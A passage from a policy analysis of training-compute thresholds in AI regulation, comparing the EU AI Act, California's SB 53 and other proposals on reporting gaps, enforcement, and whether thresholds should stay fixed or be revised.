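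| Report of a critical safety incident, normally within 15 days | Yes | Yes | State office, then yearly totals |

None of these documents has to give the model's training compute. The existence of a report doesn't show that a model is above 10^26 FLOP either, because developers can meet the duty with the system cards that many of them publish anyway, and a reader can't tell which cards the law required. Anthropic, for example, publishes such cards for its Claude models, most of which, it says, took less than 10^26 FLOP in 2026.

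The summaries of internal risk are the most promising part of the law for finding unreleased models. A large developer that uses such a model heavily should describe the risks to California's Office of Emergency Services. But developers need not include how many models exist or how large they are, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The office's yearly public report, due from January 2027, covers only incidents.

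A smaller company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations and does not release it does not have to file any reports unless a serious incident occurs. A secretive laboratory with rich investors and no customers could easily fit that description.

The way SB 53 counts fine-tuning leaves another gap. A model's total includes the original run and all later training, but a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. Suppose one company trains an open model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25. The result is a frontier model, at 1.1 × 10^26, but on a plain reading neither company is a frontier developer, so nobody has to report it. In the EU, the first company would already have had to notify the Commission, because its run was nine times the threshold there.

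New York's amended RAISE Act will also require large frontier developers to register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The register gives officials a list of companies to question, but a company that considers itself below the threshold won't be on it. Illinois adds independent audits of large developers. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its safety procedures may accept the company's own list of covered models. To find a missing one, the auditor would have to examine the compute records of models the company left out. Neither act appears to require developers to disclose training compute.

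### Which runs the rules would reveal

The table shows how these rules apply to the six kinds of unreported run. Its last column lists what the federal order would have revealed if it had stayed in force.

| Kind of run | EU | California | Federal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known model with no published compute figure | Figure goes to the Commission above 10^25 FLOP, or on request | No figure | Reported above 10^26 |
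| Internal model | Disputed | Perhaps, through a large developer's risk summaries | Reported above 10^26 |
| Minor model | Documentation on request, unless open-source | Nothing | Nothing |
| Experiment or abandoned run | A large run, if the developer gave notice before stopping | Nothing about the run itself | A large run, if planned to exceed 10^26 |
| Run that someone wrongly failed to report | Only after a tip or investigation | Only after a tip or investigation | Perhaps a clue from cluster reports |
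| Deliberately hidden run | Only after a tip or investigation | Only after a tip or investigation | Perhaps a clue from cluster reports |

New York's register and Illinois's audits would change little in the California column, though a thorough auditor might find a training run that a developer should have reported.

The EU's rules cover known models well but internal and hidden training runs less well, and those runs matter more. The federal order would have covered internal models better because it applied to training itself. The EU's rules mostly depend on a model reaching the market, and California's public reports depend on its release.

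### The developer decides whether it is covered

Under each of these laws, the developer calculates for itself whether it has to report. If it concludes that its model is below the threshold, it normally files nothing, so California would see no difference between a developer whose total of 9 × 10^25 FLOP is honest and one whose total is false.

The problem is more serious in the American states than in the EU. The leading models are well above 10^25 FLOP, so a developer would have to understate its compute severely to escape the EU's duty to notify. But if Anthropic's disclosure is right, many capable models are near 10^26 FLOP. Whether state law covers them can depend on whether a developer counts the generation of synthetic data, or on how it estimates the utilisation of its chips. California doesn't prescribe a method for either. It also doesn't ask for the compute figure, so officials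 can't see how close a developer came to the threshold or how it calculated its compute.

It would help a good deal if every developer above some lower threshold, such as 3 × 10^25 FLOP, had to report its total training compute and how it calculated that total. Developers would still do the counting, but officials could later compare the reported figure with chip purchases or an employee's account.

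### Fines, whistleblowers and requests

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. For one missing report, that is about 0.6% of the roughly $160 million cost of a 10^26 FLOP run. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million while the bill was under debate. The penalty applies only to large developers, so smaller ones have duties but face no fine under this law for ignoring them. New York can fine up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is still small compared with the cost of a large run. The EU's fine of 3% of turnover could deter a developer that thinks the Commission might find out.

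The AI Office is most likely to learn of a hidden training run from a whistleblower. It has opened a secure channel for people who work with AI developers and promises to treat their reports confidentially, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Companies that build products on someone else's model have a separate channel. They may notice faulty documentation, but they cannot see models the developer keeps to itself.

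California gives whistleblowers stronger legal protection but covers fewer people. Its special protections apply to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can sue an employer that retaliates, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. Once they show that their disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

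An engineer who schedules jobs on the training cluster knows far more about compute than most safety staff, but may not qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protections. California's general whistleblower law still protects such employees if they report a violation. Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's protections during the debate. This is unfortunate for compute oversight, because contractors may build or run parts of a data centre.

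California dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030, and SB 53 creates no power like the Commission's to demand documents. That power is probably the best existing remedy when a model's developer is known. The Commission could use it to ask every company on Epoch AI's list of models with unknown compute for parameters, training tokens and chip-hours, as well as total training compute. Its staff could then compare the operation count with the hardware count, as outsiders did for Llama 3.1 405B, and ask about any large gap.

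Even so, the companies that get such requests may not be the ones that most need checking. The Future of Life Institute notes that for companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, the Commission plans to focus on whether they follow the code and to show them increased trust. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which own or rent a large part of the world's AI chips. A developer that has never released a model may not get a request, because the Commission may not know about it.

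## Stable or revised figures as the basis for thresholds

A regulator that has no figure from the developer must rely on outside estimates, which keep changing. When these estimates change, an absolute threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP, stays the same, but a relative threshold can move with them.

### When the figure for a model changes

Suppose the line is 10^26 FLOP and an outsider estimates that a model took 1.3 × 10^26. The model may really be below the line. Errors in compute estimates tend to be multiplicative, so an estimate is about as likely to be twice too high as twice too low. If these errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure is below the line is

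P = Φ(−ln(E ÷ L) ÷ σ)

where E is the estimate, L the line and σ the typical error (one standard deviation) on the logarithmic scale. Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. With a typical error of a factor of two, σ is ln 2, or 0.69. Since ln 1.3 is 0.26, the estimate is only 0.38 standard deviations above the line, and the chance that the model is really below it is 35%. With a typical error of 30%, the estimate is a full standard deviation above the line and the chance falls to 16%.

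| Estimate (FLOP) | Typical error of 30% | Factor of two | Factor of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 16% | 35% | 41% |
| 2 × 10^26 | 0.4% | 16% | 26% |
| 5 × 10^26 | Almost nil | 1% | 7% |

Epoch AI's estimates from test scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so for many secretive developers the column to use is one of the last two in the table. Even with a typical error of a factor of two, an estimate has to reach about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP before anyone can be 95% sure that the model exceeds the threshold.

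These chances hold if models of different sizes are equally common on a logarithmic scale, as they roughly are in Kumar and Manning's main forecast. If smaller models are more common, as in their correction for missing data, a high estimate is more likely to be an overestimate of a smaller model's compute. With k at 0.6, the middle of their corrected range, the 35% rises to 46%, which makes the estimate a poor basis for telling a company that it has broken the law.

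The same errors affect a count of models much less. The simplified version of Kumar and Manning's forecast gives about 17 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2026, and each halving of the threshold adds about four. If estimates are typically off by a factor of two, one or two models above the threshold would appear to be below it, and about as many below it would appear to be above. Three or four models would be misclassified, but the count would still be about 17.

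Errors cancel like this only if they are independent. If every estimate were double the true value, the true count would be about 13, and Anthropic's claim that outsiders overestimate its compute suggests that errors can be biased in one direction. Still, outside estimates are better evidence of how many models a threshold covers than of which models it covers.

### When the line itself moves

Suppose a rule covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date. Analysts estimate that run at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold is 5 × 10^25 and a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP is exempt. They then learn that the largest run used fewer chips than they thought and lower their estimate to 3 × 10^26. The threshold falls to 3 × 10^25, and the rule now covers the smaller model, which has not changed. Its developer may have finished training it months ago and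 may be unable to check the estimate that brought it under the rule.

The threshold can also rise. If a rival then trains a model with 10^27 FLOP, the threshold goes up to 10^26 FLOP, and the rule no longer covers any model between 3 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, however dangerous it may be.

Current figures for the largest run differ by more than those in this example. If the threshold were one-tenth of the largest run's compute, David Sacks's figure of roughly 10^27 FLOP for leading models would set it at 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, the highest on its published list, would set it at 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

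A regulator could avoid this disagreement by using the developers' confidential reports. But if it then published the threshold, anyone could multiply it by ten and learn how much compute the largest run used. The regulator could reveal less by rounding the threshold to values such as 1, 3 or 10 × 10^25, so that a threshold of 3 × 10^25 would show only that the largest run used between about 2 and 5 × 10^26. Rounding would also keep small revisions from moving the threshold. With these values, it would have been 3 × 10^25 both before and after the correction from 5 to 3 × 10^26.

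If a threshold is set relative to the largest training run in the world and that run is secret, the threshold will be too low and the rule will cover more models than intended. Overestimating the largest run makes the threshold too high and exempts models that the rule was meant to cover.

The main advantage of a relative line is a steadier workload. Kumar and Manning forecast that developers will release a median of 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. For a fixed line of 10^26 FLOP, their medians imply about 17 new models in 2026, 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028. The simplified version of their model shows where the steadiness comes from. If s is the largest run's share of the year's training compute, the number of models within a factor of ten of that run is

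N = (1 ÷ s) × ln 10

If the largest run's share of training compute, s, is 16%, the formula gives about 14 models a year. The year's total compute cancels out, so growth doesn't change the count. But the forecast assumes that the largest run keeps roughly the same share and that developers keep dividing the rest in the same way, so the steady count largely results from those assumptions. If the largest run took 5% of training compute, the formula would give 46 models a year, and if it took half, fewer than five.

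Relative thresholds also withstand errors that affect all estimates by the same factor. If every estimate is double the true figure, the threshold doubles too, and the rule covers the same models. A fixed threshold handles an error in the estimate for the largest run better, because that estimate doesn't affect whether other models are covered.

### The case for figures that stay put

Developers have to plan large runs months ahead, and a fixed threshold lets them know in advance what the law will require. This matters most in the EU, where a developer may have to notify the Commission before training begins. Under a relative threshold, a correction to a competitor's compute figure could bring an exempt run under the law partway through training.

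A fixed threshold also leaves less to dispute, because the only figure in question is the developer's own total, and the developer has the logs. If the threshold were set relative to the largest training run, a company could also contest the figure for that run. A rival usually did that run and keeps the evidence secret, so a court would have to examine the rival's data centre to decide the company's duties.

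However, the level of capability that a fixed threshold corresponds to can change. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train in the first year would then take 3.3 × 10^25 in the second and 1.1 × 10^25 in the third. After two years, a developer could be certain that the law doesn't apply to a model as capable as those it was meant to cover. Even in the first year, a developer can't be completely certain whether the law applies, because it must still decide how to count synthetic data and earlier training.

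### The case for revising them

An exhaustive estimate, revised as evidence arrives, leaves out fewer models than a list does, which helps a government decide how many officials it needs. Kumar and Manning warn that governments that underestimate the number of covered models may fail to build enough capacity or may burden too many developers. A government that relies on Epoch AI's published count of models above 10^25 FLOP, which has not changed since mid-2025, could easily underestimate the number.

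Revision would also let the law keep up with technology, but it isn't obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall, and Heim and Koessler give reasons for both. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, because dangerous abilities then need less compute. But cheaper computing and better algorithms also let less wealthy developers cross a fixed threshold, which burdens more developers and makes oversight more expensive. That is a reason to raise it, as is evidence that the models it covers pose little risk. The right threshold also depends on how well society can withstand attacks and how many people are trying to carry them out.

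A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest run depends only on that run's size, so it ignores most of these considerations. On Kumar and Manning's median assumptions, the largest run will take about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028, which would put the threshold at 2 × 10^27. If Anthropic is right that some of its most capable models of 2026 took less than 10^26, this threshold would exempt successors trained with up to twenty times that much compute. It would keep pace with spending on chips but not with risk, which seems a decisive objection to using a relative threshold on its own.

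Epoch AI has also revised its counts because it changed its definitions or how it classified companies, not because AI development had changed. A legal threshold based on those counts would have moved too.

### How official statistics handle revisions

Government statisticians have revised published figures for decades. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes its first estimate of a quarter's economic output about a month after the quarter ends, then publishes two more, and revises past years in annual updates. It announces the release dates beforehand, and archives keep the superseded figures, so anyone can look up the estimate that was current on a given date.

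Those archives matter when people judge old decisions. In *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data* (2001), Athanasios Orphanides applied a well-known formula for setting interest rates to both the figures the Federal Reserve had at the time and the later revised figures. The recommended rates differed considerably, so anyone who relied on the revised data would have misread what the central bank was responding to. By the same reasoning, a developer that checked the threshold properly before training has not broken the rules if somebody later corrects the data behind it.

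American tax law bases thresholds on revised statistics but keeps them predictable. Since 2018, income-tax brackets have risen each year with a price index that statisticians keep revising for months after its first release. The law specifies which published values count for each year, so later revisions don't change past tax bills.

Compute estimates are much less ready than national output figures to serve as a basis for thresholds. No statistical agency has the power to collect the data, and Epoch AI, a private institute, doesn't announce all its changes of definition. The errors are also far larger. Overstating a country's output by a factor of two would alarm statisticians, but an error of that size is ordinary when estimating the compute used in a secret training run.

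### Who may move the line

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects, normally within three months. The article mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. Kumar and Manning point out that the Commission can raise or lower the threshold.

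California has considered similar powers but so far rejected them. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, with a board's approval, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. If the agency missed its first deadline, the old definition would have remained in force until it adopted a regulation.

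An earlier version of SB 53, now law, would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, and the final version leaves it to the legislature to change the definition. The state's Department of Technology assesses the definitions every year and recommends whether to update them. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

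The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets out several criteria the department must weigh. Developers should preferably be able to tell before training whether the law covers them. The test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer. The department must also consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and align with a federal definition where this fits the state law's purposes.

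A fixed compute threshold is simple and can be known early, but it is hard to verify because California doesn't collect the compute totals. A relative threshold based on outside estimates would be worse in all three respects. The instruction to align with federal law could matter more than any of these criteria, since California's officials might soon recommend a threshold that Congress adopts.

Advice also takes time to become law. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, a year after the first report. If the compute needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, the new threshold would be three times too high when it took effect, unless the legislature had allowed for further progress.

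Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that Congress should not copy this procedure. California passes hundreds of bills a year and can probably fix an outdated definition, but changing a federal law can take years even when most people agree on the change. This is a strong argument for letting a federal agency change the threshold.

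One objection to letting an agency revise thresholds is that it could misuse the power. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes an early complaint that the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill with a 10^26 threshold, would leave freely downloadable models alone at first but let a regulator move the thresholds later to reach them. Mowshowitz dismisses this, replying that no bill can both guarantee that anyone may release any open model, whatever happens, and deal with catastrophic risks. The worry is reasonable if the power is unlimited, but a law could require the agency to publish its evidence, cap how far the threshold moves in a year and let developers challenge the decision in court.

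### The dispute over 10^25

In its *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026), Anthropic proposed a lower threshold for large companies. Federal duties would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year, with safeguards against overly broad discretion. Anthropic adds that a capability-based test may become necessary if dangerous models take less and less compute to train.

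This was a change of position. When Anthropic supported SB 53, it saw 10^26 as a starting point, according to Sam McCandlish, one of its founders. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* describes an earlier Anthropic proposal that used only financial thresholds. It suggested covering companies with yearly revenue of around $100 million, or research or capital spending of around $1 billion.

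The dispute intensified on 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published proposals for federal law. David Sacks replied the same day that a 10^25 threshold was about a hundred times too low for rules aimed at the leading models. According to EconoTimes, he argued that it would impose costs on smaller firms and independent developers that large companies could absorb more easily.

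The factor of a hundred depends on Sacks's own figure for leading models. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3 is 46 times the proposed threshold, and the factor would be less than ten for most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

His point about small firms is a weak objection to the design that Anthropic published in June, because its duties apply only to companies that exceed a revenue or spending limit. At $2 per H100-hour and 35% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $16 million. A start-up that raised enough money for one such run would be far below both limits, while a company that spends $1 billion a year on research could pay for it with less than 2% of that budget. The financial tests therefore mostly determine which companies are covered, and the compute test mainly exempts rich companies that train only small models.

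Sacks's objection applies better to a simple amendment of the state laws. In California, frontier developers with revenue below $500 million already have some duties, such as publishing basic facts about each new model. If the legislature lowered the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations and changed nothing else, those duties would also apply to firms that can afford a $16 million training run but not a compliance department.

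Exempting small companies also carries a risk. MiniMax's R&D compute budget in the year to September 2025 could have paid for about nine runs of 10^25 FLOP, and the company would probably still have been exempt under Anthropic's tests. The findings in SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, state that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. Choosing a financial limit means assuming that this is still some way off.

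McCandlish argues that the current state threshold already misses too much. According to IT之家, he said that relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. The article gives no compute figure for the OpenAI models involved, so outsiders can't check his claim. If he is right, the incident is the best evidence so far that the threshold is too high, because it involved an actual attack.

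### California's report of November 2026

On 18 November, California published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by the state's Government Operations Agency with advice from four outside experts. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the main proposals, which include state standards, independent testing throughout training and use, and the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The listed proposals do not include a new figure to replace 10^26.

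The governor's office says the baseline standards should apply to "all AI companies". Taken literally, this means the compute threshold would not matter for those duties. Other proposals still need a definition of size. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that one would require developers of "large AI systems" to show they can shut their models down. The legislature would have to decide whether 10^26 operations marks such a system.

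Developers would also have to disclose in the report how much compute they devote to automating AI development, and the state could cap that amount, according to Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. The cap would apply to a company's activity over a period, so nobody would need to decide which of several related models each operation belongs to, and a company could not avoid the cap by splitting a large run into smaller ones.

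The new difficulty would be deciding what counts as automated research. A company uses AI to develop AI both when an engineer asks a model to fix a program and when a group of agents plans and runs experiments overnight. A company near the cap would have an incentive to describe the agents' work as ordinary help for engineers. Inspectors would have to look at what the chips were doing, as they would in compute accounting.

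These disclosures would still be useful under the existing per-model threshold. Much of the compute that the threshold doesn't count goes into experiments and synthetic data, and automated research probably accounts for a growing share. Officials who knew the size of this uncounted compute could see whether a developer was making its final training runs smaller while using much more compute on the work that supports them.

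None of this is law. The legislature was due back on 7 December 2026, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue the plan. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape California's policy for years. It also says that rules made too soon may lock in a bad approach, while waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed to serious risks. The same tradeoff applies to setting a compute threshold.

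### Tests other than compute

Some critics would rather not use compute as the main trigger. Jackson (2025) explains in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* that Newsom's central complaint about SB 1047 was that it targeted large models regardless of their risk. The experts he then appointed broadly agreed. Their 2025 report found fixed thresholds both too narrow and too broad, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*. A small model that helps people write malware might need scrutiny, while a large one used only to analyse a company's data might not.

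According to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, the experts also wanted lawmakers to consider a model's capabilities, number of commercial users and level of risk. A draft of the report, quoted in BCLP's *From Veto to Victory*, called for thresholds to be "flexible and readily updated to avoid ossification". Newsom nevertheless signed SB 53 a few months later, which set a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations.

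The critics are right that the amount of compute doesn't determine the danger, but their alternatives are harder to use when a regulator first has to decide which developers to examine.

| Test | When a developer knows the result | Who else can check | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly, before training | A cloud company, if the chips are rented | Efficient or distilled models |
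| Revenue | Before training, from last year's accounts | Auditors | Developers without customers |
| Research spending | Roughly, before training | Auditors | Cheap projects that copy known methods |
| Number of users | After release | Partly, through surveys and web traffic | Internal models |
| Capability | After at least some training | Evaluators with access to the model | Abilities that nobody tested for |

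Heim and Koessler accept that risk estimates and capability tests track danger better than compute does. They still prefer compute as the first filter, but for later stages they suggest combining it with capability tests to find the most capable models, and with the number of users to find the most widely used ones.

"Effective compute" adjusts the number of operations for progress in algorithms. If a new method gets the same result from a third of the operations, 5 × 10^25 FLOP with that method counts as 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A fixed threshold in effective compute would keep its meaning better than one in plain FLOP. But somebody would have to estimate the efficiency of each developer's secret methods and would surely revise that estimate often, so the uncertainty would move from the threshold to the developer's total.

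Thresholds based on capability tests also need regular revision. Models reach the top of a test within a year or two, evaluators replace it with a harder one, and officials then have to decide which new score corresponds to the old limit. The advantage of these thresholds is that the revisions concern what models can do, which is ultimately what the law is about.

Amodei's proposals of 30 November base the most severe measures on a model's capability. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the government could block the training or use of a model whose abilities exceed certain limits if safeguards have not improved to match. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a highly capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day pause. Basing the most severe measures on capability fits Heim and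 Koessler's view that compute should serve only as a first filter.

Other proposals use several measures of size. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists company value, capital raised, research spending, revenue, number of employees, and training compute above 10^26 or a threshold that a commission may adjust. It also adds a separate requirement about capability. A long list makes it harder for a developer to avoid the law by staying small on one measure. But the more measures a law uses, the harder it is for a developer to know whether the law covers it, and financial tests don't work for a government programme that has no revenue and no published budget.

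### A design that uses both kinds of figure

The arguments so far favour using the two kinds of figure for different purposes. A developer's duties should depend on its own count, made by a method that the regulator prescribes. Revised outside estimates should inform regular reviews of the threshold, and any new threshold should apply only to later models.

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP throughout 2027. A review that autumn finds that several models trained with around 5 × 10^25 FLOP have passed tests for dangerous cyber abilities. The regulator lowers the threshold to 3 × 10^25 FLOP for every run that starts in 2028 or later. A developer that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2027 relied on the old threshold and gets no new duties for that model, and everyone planning a run for 2028 knows the new threshold in advance.

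The review would use outside estimates in aggregate, where they are most accurate. A single estimate with a typical error of a factor of two is a poor guide to a particular model's compute, but the average of ten independent estimates with that error would typically be off by only about 25%. If the threshold moves only in steps of about a factor of three, as from 10^26 to 3 × 10^25, ordinary corrections to the estimates won't change it. The regulator would have to watch for errors that are all in the same direction, which developers' reports are the best way to correct. Reports from developers somewhat below the threshold would be especially useful because they would show how much compute a capable model now takes.

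Outside estimates could also prompt an inquiry. If an analyst estimates that an undeclared model was trained with 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, the chance that it exceeded a 10^26 threshold may be about 65%. That is too low to justify a fine but high enough to justify asking for the developer's chip-hours. The Commission can already request these figures. California would first need the power to demand them, or independent auditors with access to them.

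Exempting earlier models from a new threshold could let developers evade it. A developer could start a run in December, before the threshold changes in January, and then keep training the same model for years. Two ideas in the EU's rules could limit this. The first is the test of whether an outside company modifying a model has used more than a third of the original compute. If this test also applied to the original developer, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP could receive about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP of further training before the new threshold applied to it. The second is an expiry date for the exemption, like the two years that the EU gave models already on the market in August 2025. An expiry date seems essential, because an old model can become more dangerous without further training if people find better ways to use it.

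The regulator's power to change the threshold would still need limits. The regulator could publish its evidence and a draft of the new threshold six months ahead, and make at most one change a year except in an emergency. If it missed a review, the existing threshold would stay in force, as under SB 1047. Lowering the threshold by a factor of three each year would be just fast enough if better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. If progress were faster, even a well-run review would fall behind, and the regulator would have to rely more on capability tests.
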